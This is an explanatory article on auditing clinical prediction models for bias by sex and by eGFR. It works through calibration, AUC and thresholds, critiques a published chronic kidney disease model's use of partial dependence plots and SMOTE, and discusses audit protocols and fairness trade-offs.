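# Auditing a Clinical Prediction Model for Bias by Sex and by Laboratory Values

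## Prediction models, eGFR and the meanings of bias

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that they have or will develop a condition. Some are short regression equations, and others are machine-learning programs too complex to work through by hand. Doctors and hospitals use them to decide whom to test, refer or treat. A model can be accurate across a whole population but wrong for some kinds of patient within it, and an audit for bias is a search for such errors. Auditors often compare groups such as women and men, but a model's errors can also vary with a laboratory value. In kidney disease, the obvious one to check is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood.

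### From a risk to an action

A model's output is the probability of some outcome, usually within some period, such as an 8% chance of kidney failure within five years. Nobody can check that number against the one patient it belongs to. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point out that an individual's probability is unobservable; we only learn whether the event happened. Either result is compatible with an 8% chance. An auditor can instead check whether, among many patients with a prediction near 8%, about 8 in 100 went on to kidney failure. A model's accuracy is therefore always judged on some group of patients, and choosing a different group can change the verdict.

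The decision threshold is the predicted risk at or above which the model flags a patient for action. Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), which publishes the standard international guidelines on kidney disease, suggests several thresholds in its *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024). A five-year kidney failure risk of 3% to 5% can support referral to a kidney specialist. A two-year risk above 10% can guide the timing of care by a multidisciplinary team, and a two-year risk above 40% can guide preparations for dialysis or a transplant. KDIGO advises doctors to weigh these thresholds alongside other criteria, including eGFR.

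Any threshold implies a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of ovarian surgery, where a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. By the same arithmetic, a 5% threshold for referral means accepting up to 19 unneeded referrals for each needed one. Whether that ratio is acceptable is a medical question, and Van Calster and colleagues object to letting a statistical formula choose the threshold.

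### The basic measures, on 100 invented patients

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model predicts the five-year risk of a kidney outcome in 100 patients and gives only three different predictions.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Outcomes expected | Outcomes observed | Patients without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50 | 2 | 2 | 48 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| 25% | 20 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
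| All | 100 | 10 | 12 | 88 |

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the proportion of patients who have the outcome. Its simplest measure is the O/E ratio, the observed number of outcomes divided by the expected number, where the expected number is the sum of everyone's predicted risks. Here it is 12/10, or 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimated risk, and a ratio below 1 that it overestimated it. (With numbers this small, chance could easily account for the two extra cases.)

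A model can predict poorly even when its overall ratio is good. If the three rows had produced 5, 3 and 2 outcomes, the total would have matched the expected 10, but the patients with the lowest predictions would have had two and a half times their expected number. Analysts therefore also draw a calibration plot, which shows the observed proportion against the predicted risk across the whole range. Perfect calibration follows the diagonal line. The calibration slope summarises the spread of the predictions. It is below 1 when they are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

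In statistics, discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it, and has nothing to do with prejudice. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that the model correctly ranks a random pair of patients, one with the outcome and one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 100 patients yield 12 × 88 = 1,056 such pairs. The patient with the outcome had the higher prediction in 636 of them, and the two predictions were equal in 284, each of which counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is therefore (636 + 142)/1,056, or 0.74.

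The remaining measures need a threshold. At 10%, the model flags the 50 patients in the lower two rows. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 10 of 12, or 83%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 48 of 88, or 55%. Of the 50 flagged patients, 10 had the outcome, so the positive predictive value is 20%. Raising the threshold to 25% lowers sensitivity to 50% and raises specificity to 84% without changing the model.

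Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. It is the proportion of patients who are true positives minus the proportion who are false positives, with each false positive weighted by the odds of the threshold (1 to 9 for a threshold of 10%). The model's net benefit is 0.10 − 0.40/9, or about 0.056. Flagging everybody would give 0.022 and flagging nobody would give zero, so the model is worth using at this threshold.

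A model's calibration can worsen without any change in its discrimination. Halving every prediction in the table leaves the ranking the same, so the AUC is still 0.74. But the expected number of outcomes falls from 10 to 5, the O/E ratio doubles to 2.4, and the 30 patients in the middle row, four of whom had the outcome, fall below the 10% threshold. Milder errors of this kind occur in real models. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was an excellent 0.91, but the women had 23% more malignancies than predicted. An audit that compares only AUCs between groups would miss such an error.

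Ideally, a model's predictions would match the observed proportions for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call this strong calibration and consider it unachievable in practice. The workable compromise is to check calibration within subgroups, which the auditor must choose.

### What eGFR is, and where sex comes into it

The glomerular filtration rate is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 m². Measuring it directly takes an injected marker and repeated samples, so laboratories normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. KDIGO (2024) sorts the result into categories:

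| Category | eGFR (mL/min/1.73 m²) | Description |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 90 or more | Normal or high |
| G2 | 60–89 | Slightly reduced |
| G3a | 45–59 | Slightly to moderately reduced |
| G3b | 30–44 | Moderately to severely reduced |
| G4 | 15–29 | Severely reduced |
| G5 | Below 15 | Kidney failure |

Chronic kidney disease (CKD) stages 3 to 5 correspond to eGFR categories G3a to G5, provided that the low eGFR lasts at least three months. A patient with an eGFR of 60 or more has CKD only if there is another lasting sign of kidney damage, such as albumin in the urine. A single low reading does not establish CKD, because it may follow a recent acute injury. The initial eGFR, on record when the model makes its prediction, is often a single reading, so the patients in an audit with an initial eGFR below 60 can differ from those with CKD stages 3 to 5.

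The equation that American guidance now favours for creatinine alone is the 2021 version from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a reference page from the US kidney institute, gives it as:

eGFR = 142 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

SCr is serum creatinine in mg/dL. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Only one of the two creatinine terms affects eGFR at a time, because the other equals 1. As creatinine rises, eGFR falls slowly below κ and steeply above it, where doubling creatinine cuts eGFR by more than half.

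A woman and a man are both 55 and both have a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL. The age term is 0.9938^55 = 0.7103 for each of them. The man's creatinine equals his κ, so both creatinine terms are 1 and his eGFR is 142 × 0.7103, about 101. The woman's creatinine is 1.286 times her κ, and 1.286^(−1.2) is 0.7397, so her eGFR is 142 × 0.7397 × 0.7103 × 1.012, about 75. He is in G1 and she is in G2, despite having the same age and creatinine. Nearly all of the gap comes from κ, since the factor of 1.012 raises her eGFR by only 1.2%.

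The reason for the adjustment is that women have less muscle than men on average and so make less creatinine. A given blood level therefore indicates weaker filtration in a woman than in a man. In *Sex- and age-specific associations between body composition markers and estimated glomerular filtration*, a population study of 4,337 adults, median creatinine was 85 µmol/L in men and 69 in women (0.96 and 0.78 mg/dL). But median eGFR, calculated with an equation that also uses the blood protein cystatin C, was 94 in men and 95 in women.

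The eGFR calculation therefore already includes sex, and removing sex from a model's inputs does not remove its influence if eGFR remains. An eGFR band, a range of values that an auditor treats as one group, also corresponds to different creatinine levels in women and men. At age 55, the band from 60 to 89 covers creatinine of roughly 0.78 to 1.09 mg/dL in women and 0.99 to 1.39 mg/dL in men. An auditor who compares women and men within that band is comparing people with similar estimated filtration, and would get a different result by matching them on creatinine.

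Auditors also need to know which equation produced their eGFR values. The 2009 equation included a coefficient for race that was removed in the 2021 equation. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that American health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, so a dataset that spans several hospitals or years may well contain values from both.

### Three findings that all go by the name of bias

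People use the word "bias" for at least three different findings, and they call for different responses.

Sometimes "bias" only means that predictions differ between groups, and that difference may be correct. For example, a model should predict a higher risk of kidney failure for patients with an eGFR of 35 than for patients with an eGFR of 95. A model without error can also have different sensitivity in different groups. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, simulated two million patients in two groups, with average risks of 7.1% and 13.0%, and tested the same formula that had generated the outcomes. Calibration was perfect and the AUC was 0.68 in both groups. At a 10% threshold, however, sensitivity was 42% in the low-risk group and 78% in the other, because a larger share of the low-risk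 group's cases had predicted risks below the threshold. A gap in sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that a model is wrong, which is a reason to decide early which measures will count.

Subgroup bias is a systematic error in the predictions for one group, whether or not it is also unjust. Ladin and colleagues illustrate it with data on more than a million Americans with prediabetes, among whom Black patients develop diabetes about 35% more often than White patients. A model without race as an input underestimated Black patients' risk. If a clinic had offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would have made up 31% of that quarter under this model and 51% under one that included race. The model without race made predictions for the two groups too similar, so equal predictions across groups are not evidence of accuracy.

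Bias can also mean injustice, the subject of fairness. Whether differences in a model's behaviour wrong some group is an ethical and legal question that statistics can inform but can't settle. For Ladin and colleagues, much depends on what the prediction is for. When a patient is deciding whether to have a biopsy, overestimating and underestimating the risk are both harmful, so the patient wants an accurate estimate. When a hospital is rationing a scarce treatment, each patient wants priority over the others, and even a perfectly accurate model may allocate the treatment in a way that people have good grounds to call unfair.

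A model can also pass every accuracy check and still treat people unfairly if the outcome it predicts is a poor proxy for what matters. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known American case, uncovered by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which an algorithm used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, the algorithm underestimated their needs. Checking its predictions against recorded costs would not have exposed the problem.

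### Why errors along eGFR matter

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic for which differences in treatment raise a question of fairness. Matos and colleagues list age, race or ethnicity, sex or gender, and socioeconomic status as examples, and note that such lists often come from the law. An eGFR band is not normally a sensitive attribute. It describes kidney function, it can change within months, and clinicians routinely treat patients differently because of it. An error that varies with eGFR could reasonably be called a problem of accuracy rather than bias.

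The error harms patients whatever it is called. Suppose a model's O/E ratio is 1.5 in one eGFR band. Patients there with a predicted risk of 4% have an actual risk of about 6%, so at a 5% threshold they miss a referral they should have had. Such errors are plausible. KDIGO warns that risk equations developed for people in categories G3 to G5 may not be valid in G1 and G2.

eGFR bands also overlap with groups that the law does protect. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* gives average eGFR values from a US national survey: 116 for people in their twenties, 85 for people in their sixties and 75 for people aged 70 and over. Errors at low eGFR will therefore mostly affect older people. Disability can also affect which band a patient falls in. KDIGO lists above-knee amputation, spinal cord injury with paralysis and muscle-wasting diseases among the conditions that make creatinine-based eGFR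 less accurate. A person who has lost muscle makes less creatinine, so the equation tends to return too high a value and can place them in a band that indicates better kidney function than they have.

The overlap between ethnicity and eGFR band comes partly from measurement error in eGFR. In the data that the CKD-EPI group used to validate the 2021 creatinine equation, eGFR underestimated the measured filtration rate by a median of 3.6 mL/min/1.73 m² in Black participants and overestimated it by a median of 3.9 in everyone else. If two patients both had a true rate of 60, errors of that size would give the Black patient an eGFR of about 56 and the other patient about 64. Those values fall in different bands, so a model that is wrong in only one of the bands would be wrong for only one of the patients, even though race is not one of its inputs.

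## A kidney disease model reported as unbiased by gender and biased by initial eGFR

An audit of a model for predicting chronic kidney disease shows how easily people confuse the different meanings of "bias". *Explainable Machine Learning System for Predicting Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nguycharoen, 2024) checked its model for bias and reported no significant bias by gender but "certain biases" concerning initial eGFR. Both conclusions rest on a kind of graph that cannot detect subgroup bias, so neither follows from the evidence. Other parts of the paper suggest that the model does have errors, possibly including one at low eGFR.

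### The patients and the model

The records came from an earlier study by Al-Shamsi, Regmi and Govender (2018), *Chronic kidney disease in patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease*. It followed 491 citizens of the United Arab Emirates who attended outpatient clinics at Tawam Hospital in Al Ain in 2008. All had cardiovascular disease or a risk factor for it, such as diabetes or smoking, and all started with an eGFR of at least 60. By June 2017, 56 of them (11.4%) had developed CKD stages 3 to 5.

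| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 250 | 241 |
| Developed CKD | 36 (14.4%) | 20 (8.3%) |
| Mean initial eGFR | 95.6 | 100.8 |
| Mean creatinine (µmol/L) | 79.0 | 56.3 |
| Diabetes | 46.4% | 41.1% |
| Coronary heart disease | 13.2% | 5.0% |
| Had ever smoked | 29.2% | 0.8% |

Men developed CKD at 1.9 times the rate of women. Adjusting for age, smoking, diabetes and other risk factors reduced the ratio to 1.25, so much of the gap seems to come from factors that differ between men and women in this population. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio was 0.66 to 2.36, which means the data are reasonably compatible with a rate for men anywhere from a third lower than women's to more than twice as high. Only 20 women developed CKD, so any check of the model by sex would be similarly uncertain.

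Nguycharoen trained five kinds of model on these records and kept the random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, because the purpose was screening and it had the highest sensitivity. Its inputs included sex, age, creatinine, eGFR, HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), blood pressure, diagnoses and medicines. Its sensitivity was 88.2%, its specificity 64.1% and its AUC 0.840. An earlier random forest for the same patients, from *A Machine Learning Analysis of Health Records of Patients* (Chicco, Lovejoy and Oneto, 2021), had a lower sensitivity of 79.3%, but a higher specificity of 85.2% and a higher AUC of 0.885. The newer model was no better at ranking patients, so it apparently caught more cases because it flagged more people.

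### The two plots

Nguycharoen had a good reason to look at eGFR, because patients with a low initial eGFR start close to the diagnostic cut-off of 60. An auditor who checked only a list of sensitive attributes would have missed eGFR.

For both checks Nguycharoen used a partial dependence plot, a graph of a model's average prediction as one input varies and the others keep their recorded values. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (2021) gives the formal definition as an expectation over the distribution of the other inputs. In practice that means an average over patients, so the height of the curve at a value v is:

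PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, x₁) + f(v, x₂) + … + f(v, xₙ)]

The model is f, the number of patients is n, and x₁ is everything on record about the first patient except the input of interest. To find the height of the curve at an eGFR of 62, the analyst changes every patient's eGFR to 62 and nothing else, then averages the model's predictions. Repeating this at other values traces the curve. For sex there are only two points, one with all patients entered as women and one with all entered as men.

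The average prediction was slightly lower for women than for men, which Nguycharoen took to mean there was no obvious gender bias. The eGFR curve was higher at low values than at high ones. It fell most between 86 and 106 and was flatter towards both ends. Nguycharoen took this slope as a sign of "some degree of bias".

### Why neither plot can test for bias

The formula uses predictions but no outcomes. Once the model is trained, shuffling the column that records who developed CKD would not change either plot. The plots show how the model responds to an input, but not whether it should respond that way.

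A flat line can therefore hide large errors. A useless model that gives all 491 patients the same risk of 11.4% has a perfectly flat plot for sex, but it predicts 27.5 cases among the women, who had 20, and 28.5 among the men, who had 36. The O/E ratios are 0.73 and 1.26, so this model overestimates women's risk and underestimates men's. A perfectly accurate model would have a steep eGFR curve wherever risk really changes with eGFR, so an audit that counts a slope as bias would fail it and pass the useless model.

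Averaging can also hide errors. If entering a patient as a woman raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others, the changes can cancel out and leave two nearly equal averages. *VINE* (2019) presents a tool for examining what such averages hide, and notes more generally that combining the curves for individual cases obscures their different shapes.

The gender plot shows only whether changing the sex entry alone has much effect on the prediction, which might be useful to someone worried that the model directly penalises women. But the model also receives information about sex through creatinine and eGFR, and in this cohort sex is associated with smoking and heart disease.

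### Patients who could not exist

Nguycharoen acknowledged that a partial dependence plot assumes the input of interest to be independent of the others. Here the assumption fails badly, because eGFR is a formula applied to three of the other inputs: creatinine, age and sex. (Al-Shamsi and colleagues used the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, without its race coefficient.)

One patient in Nguycharoen's paper was a 57-year-old woman with a creatinine of 59 µmol/L and an eGFR of 98. The curve's height at an eGFR of 62 depends partly on what the model would predict for her if her eGFR were 62 and her other values, including creatinine, stayed the same. But a woman her age with an eGFR of 62 would have a creatinine of about 89 µmol/L. No laboratory could report an eGFR of 62 with a creatinine of 59 for her, and the model was trained on no real patients like that.

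The gender plot has the same fault, though it is easier to overlook. Another patient was a 36-year-old man with a creatinine of 79 and an eGFR of 110. When the analyst changes his gender to female, both numbers stay the same, but a real woman of 36 with a creatinine of 79 would have an eGFR of about 83. In effect, the plot compares women and men who have the same age, creatinine and eGFR, which is impossible under the eGFR equation.

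*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that when inputs depend on one another, the method creates unrealistic records in regions where the model had little or no training data, which can make the results misleading. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) makes the stronger claim that if inputs partly constitute one another, varying one while fixing the rest may have no interpretation.

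This may well have flattened the eGFR curve, though it is hard to tell. When the analyst lowers a patient's eGFR to 62, the unchanged creatinine still indicates healthy kidneys, so a forest that uses both inputs would respond less than it would to a real patient with an eGFR of 62.

The right-hand end of the curve is even less reliable. Nguycharoen places eGFR values of 86 and 106 at 0.14 and 0.25 on the graph's scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, its top end is an eGFR of about 240. The cohort's mean was 98 with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a large part of the axis covers almost no patients, and the top value may be a recording error.

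### How much of the slope is real risk

A second study from the same hospital shows what happened to patients at different levels of eGFR. In *Use of estimated glomerular filtration rate to predict incident chronic kidney disease*, Al-Shamsi, Oulhaj and colleagues (2019) followed 622 patients from the outpatient clinics, also starting in 2008. Many of these patients were probably in the first study too.

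| Initial eGFR | Developed CKD within eight years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60–89 | 33.0% | 25.9–40.2% |
| 90–99 | 7.8% | 3.5–14.3% |
| 100 or more | 1.1% | 0.3–3.0% |

Observed incidence fell from a third of patients to about one in a hundred over the steepest part of Nguycharoen's curve, between initial eGFR values of 86 and 106. A model that predicted similar risks at those two values would be badly wrong. Much of the reported bias therefore reflects a real difference in risk, which the model was right to predict.

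In the 2019 cohort, each additional unit of eGFR was associated with an 8% lower hazard (the rate of developing CKD) after adjustment for age, diabetes, HbA1c and the other risk factors, so low eGFR is not just a marker for age or diabetes here. The association is this strong partly because the outcome is a later reading of the same test. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) classifies this overlap as data leakage.

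Chicco and colleagues called the relationship between initial eGFR and CKD weak in the 491 patients because the correlation coefficient was only −0.36. But the coefficient is a poor guide to risk when the outcome is yes-or-no and only 11% of patients have it, because a modest coefficient is then compatible with a thirtyfold difference in incidence between the lowest and highest eGFR bands.

The slope could still be too steep or too shallow, because the curve would fall whether the model exaggerated or understated the difference between an eGFR of 86 and one of 106.

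### Oversampling and inflated risks

The curve may also be too high. Near an eGFR of 62, the plotted average predicted risk is about 52.5%, while the observed incidence in the whole band from 60 to 89 was 33.0%. The way Nguycharoen prepared the training data is one reason to doubt the higher figure.

Developers of machine-learning models often treat a rare outcome as a defect in the data and add cases to correct it. Nguycharoen did this with a variant of SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which creates new cases with values between those of two similar patients who had the outcome. For example, it might combine a patient who has an eGFR of 70 and an HbA1c of 7% with one who has 80 and 8% to create a synthetic case with 75 and 7.5%. The usual aim is equal numbers of cases and non-cases. In the full cohort, that would mean adding 379 synthetic cases to the 56 real ones,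 to match the 435 patients who did not develop CKD.

A model trained on such data learns that about half of all patients develop the disease. If the change in frequency is the only effect, the model multiplies every patient's odds by the ratio of non-cases to cases, here 435/56, or about 7.8. A true risk of 11.4% (odds of 0.129) then becomes a predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1), and a true risk of 2.6% becomes 17%. Nguycharoen's model also gave a risk of 17% to an invented healthy woman of 25 with an eGFR of 123. The paper counted this as a pass because the model classified her as not having CKD. Yet among real patients with an eGFR of 100 or more, all with some cardiovascular risk, only 1.1% developed CKD within eight years.

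The arithmetic works well for simple models. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical prediction models on ten datasets, with and without SMOTE and two other resampling methods. One dataset had 4,407 patients with chest pain, of whom 11.1% had obstructive coronary artery disease, close to the share of cases in the Emirati cohort. SMOTE left the AUC of a logistic regression unchanged at 0.76 but moved its calibration intercept, which should be zero, from 0.05 to −2.05. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk, and this shift corresponds to inflating the odds roughly eightfold. Across all ten datasets, resampling did not systematically improve AUC and generally made calibration worse.

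*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the technique, reports the same pattern in other studies. It also describes a logistic regression experiment in which resampling improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity only as much as moving the decision threshold did. A developer who wants a more sensitive screening tool can therefore lower the threshold without changing the predicted risks.

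SMOTE may distort predicted risks less in random forests. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested SMOTE on five public datasets and found that the average gap between random forests' predicted risks and the observed proportions rose only from 0.023 to 0.033. Recalibration after training brought the gap below its level without SMOTE. So the use of SMOTE doesn't prove that Nguycharoen's predictions were too high.

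The model's published accuracy is much stronger evidence of miscalibration. Nguycharoen's examples imply a decision threshold of 50%, since a predicted risk of 45% counted as no CKD and one of 55% as CKD. If the predictions were well calibrated, at least half of the flagged patients should have developed the disease. At the cohort's incidence of 11.4%, 114 of every 1,000 patients would develop CKD. With a sensitivity of 88.2%, the model would flag 101 of them. With a specificity of 64.1%, it would also flag 318 of the 886 who do not develop CKD. Only 24% of the flagged patients would be true cases, so the O/E ratio among them is below 0.5. Neither plot could have revealed this large error, and we can't tell from the published results whether it was equally large in women and men.

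Even so, 52.5% may not be too high for patients with an eGFR near 62. Risk rises steeply as eGFR falls within the band from 60 to 89. The hazard drops 8% with each one-unit increase in eGFR, so a patient whose eGFR is ten units below another's has about 2.3 times the hazard. The real risk near 62 is probably well above the band's overall 33%, and it may exceed 50%.

The plotted figure is the average prediction for everyone in the sample, not just those patients, after the analyst has overwritten their eGFR. It therefore includes young people with no other risk factor. The sample may also have included synthetic cases. One rule that Nguycharoen extracted from the model, for patients with diabetes and an eGFR of at most 87.7, covered 40% of the data. That share seems too high for the real cohort, where 44% had diabetes and the mean eGFR was 98.

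### Two missed patients near the cut-off

The best evidence of a real error related to eGFR comes from the paper's safety assessment, which is separate from its bias analysis. Nguycharoen looked at the model's predictions for some invented patients and some real ones it had misclassified. Four of these patients had an eGFR between 60 and 62.

| Patient | eGFR | Predicted risk | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
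| Man of 75, no recorded conditions | 61.8 | 33% | CKD |
| Man of 69, smoker, treated for high blood pressure | 60.1 | 45% | CKD |
| Invented man of 80, every listed condition, treated | 61 | 76% | – |
| Invented man of 80, every listed condition, untreated | 61 | 55% | – |

The model's predictions for patients with nearly the same eGFR range from 33% to 76%, so the plot's single value of 52.5% summarizes them poorly.

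Both of the real patients had developed CKD, but the model classified them as not having it. Nguycharoen attributed the first error to low eGFR being the patient's only prominent risk factor, and suggested that in the second case the model gave too little weight to smoking. The second explanation is plausible because, in the 2018 study, patients who had ever smoked developed CKD at 2.35 times the adjusted rate of those who had not. Neither man had diabetes, and the model relied more on diabetes medicines than on any other input. It may underestimate risk in patients with low eGFR who lack the conditions that usually accompany CKD.

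Both predictions look low, given how little these men's eGFR had to fall. According to sources that Al-Shamsi and colleagues cite in the 2019 study, eGFR declines by about 0.75 to 1 unit a year with age. At that rate, the 69-year-old would cross the limit of 60 within weeks and the 75-year-old in about two years. Follow-up lasted more than eight years on average. If oversampling also inflated their predictions, the underlying estimates were even lower. Dividing the odds by 7.8 gives risks of about 10% and 6%, although Liu found that this kind of correction does not work reliably after SMOTE. Lowering all the model's predictions to fix its general overestimation could therefore worsen the error near the cut-off.

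These two men may be the only cases the model missed. Nguycharoen does not give the size of the test set, but 30% of the cohort would contain 17 cases and 131 non-cases, and the reported sensitivity and specificity match 15 and 84 of these being classified correctly. If that is right, both missed cases had an initial eGFR within two units of the diagnostic limit.

Two patients selected because the model got them wrong are still weak evidence that it underestimates risk near the cut-off. Even when a predicted risk of 33% is correct, a third of the patients given that prediction develop the disease. An auditor would have to compare predictions with outcomes for everyone whose initial eGFR was near the cut-off, including those who did not develop the disease. Al-Shamsi and colleagues made the outcomes public in 2018, in the dataset they released with their paper.

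## Writing the audit protocol before seeing the results

An auditor who has the Emirati outcomes and a model's predictions could quickly compare women with men, smokers with non-smokers and one eGFR band with another. Some of those comparisons could show a difference by chance. In twenty independent comparisons on a faultless model, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An auditor who hopes for a clean result could also drop a group or swap one measure for another until a difference disappears. To guard against both problems, the auditor finishes a written protocol before linking any predictions to outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing such protocols in advance to prevent "performance hacking".

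Developers rarely publish much fairness analysis for auditors to build on. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Comparisons of AUC by sex or race were fairly common, but none of the papers evaluated a fairness metric, a measure of how much a model's behaviour disadvantages a group.

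### The decision and its two errors

The protocol begins with the decision that the score drives, because which errors matter depends on what happens to a flagged patient. Suppose a hospital refers patients to a kidney specialist when their predicted five-year risk of CKD is 10% or more. A patient the model misses may lose years of treatment that could have slowed the disease. A patient it wrongly flags loses time, may worry, and takes an appointment that someone else needed. By choosing a 10% threshold, the hospital implicitly treats a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

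In other settings, being flagged causes the harm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied scores that estimate a criminal defendant's chance of reoffending. A high score can lead to a stricter sentence, but some similar tools are used to give extra support to the people they flag. Extra false alarms in one group would be unjust in sentencing but might benefit that group when the tool is used to allocate support.

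The weights on the two errors can also differ between patients, health systems and clinicians, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, so the protocol should record who set them and for which patients.

### The patients and the recorded outcome

The audit must use patients who resemble those the hospital will use the model for and who were not in the training data. Nguycharoen's test patients came from the same clinics and year as the training patients, so the test was an internal validation. An external validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. Calibration needs more attention in an external validation, because a model that predicts the average risk correctly in one hospital may not do so in another.

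A dataset can also misrepresent one group more than another. If doctors order kidney tests for most men but only for women with symptoms, the women in the data will be sicker than the women the model will be used on. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses causal diagrams to show that this selection can invalidate comparisons between groups unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection works. A simple precaution is to count how many patients each exclusion removes from each group.

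Unequal recording of the outcome causes a similar problem. Suppose 10% of women and 10% of men develop CKD. Confirming the diagnosis takes a second low reading, and 90% of the affected men but only 70% of the affected women return for it. The records will show CKD in 9% of men and 7% of women. A model that correctly predicts 10% for both sexes will have an O/E ratio of 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and will seem to overestimate risk, especially for women. Adjusting the model to fit the records would make it underestimate the true risk. The auditor can check for this problem before seeing any predictions by comparing how often each group had follow-up tests.

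If the recorded outcomes remain doubtful, Matos and colleagues suggest adding a measure that does not use those outcomes, such as how often the model flags patients in each group who have the same known risk factors. Like a partial dependence plot, this measure cannot show that a prediction is wrong. But it compares real patients, and an unexplained gap between groups is a reason to look for a missing risk factor or for selection in the data.

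### The groups and their combinations

Even "sex" needs a definition, so the protocol should name the database column and state what it holds. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* distinguishes biological sex from gender and warns that a variable for one often captures effects of the other. In a kidney audit, the distinction also affects the eGFR calculation, because the laboratory entered either sex or gender into the equation.

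For a kidney model, eGFR belongs on the list of groups beside sex, with any band limits fixed in advance. Combinations of groups are harder to audit because each may contain very few cases. Two sexes, four eGFR bands and three age groups make 24 combinations, so the Emirati cohort's 56 cases would average fewer than three in each. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, recommend concentrating on divisions of particular interest given known health inequalities. Clinical reasons can also justify a group. For example, the two missed patients with an eGFR just above 60 are a good reason to include people near the diagnostic limit. A workable plan is to name a few groups whose results will decide the verdict and label everything else as exploration.

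### Why no model passes every test

The protocol has to choose among measures because a model usually cannot be equal across groups on all of them. For example, a perfectly calibrated model assigns each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men a risk of either 5% or 20%, and the hospital refers everyone at 20%. Men in this example develop CKD more often than women, as in the Emirati cohort.

| | Women | Men |
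|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk (cases) | 800 (40) | 400 (20) |
| Patients at 20% risk (cases) | 200 (40) | 600 (120) |
| All cases | 80 (8%) | 140 (14%) |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 86% |
| Specificity | 83% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |

The hospital misses half of the women who develop CKD but only a seventh of the men, even though every predicted risk is correct. This happens because most women are at low risk, and 800 women with a 5% risk produce as many cases as 200 with a 20% risk. Ladin and colleagues' simulation produced the same kind of gap.

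Chouldechova gives the equation behind it:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, p is the share of the group that has the outcome, and PPV is the positive predictive value. For the women, the right-hand side is 0.08/0.92 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.50, or 0.17. For the men, it is 0.14/0.86 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.86, or 0.56. When two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot match on both sensitivity and false positive rate. They could still match on one by coincidence, so a calibrated model usually, but not always, has different sensitivity in the two groups.

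Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to receive a high-risk score. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

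Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average prediction in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average prediction in both groups for people without it. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. The second condition fails in the table, where the average prediction for patients who develop CKD is 12.5% for women and 17.9% for men. The theorem applies however the developer builds the model. A companion theorem shows that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the outcome is nearly equally common in both groups.

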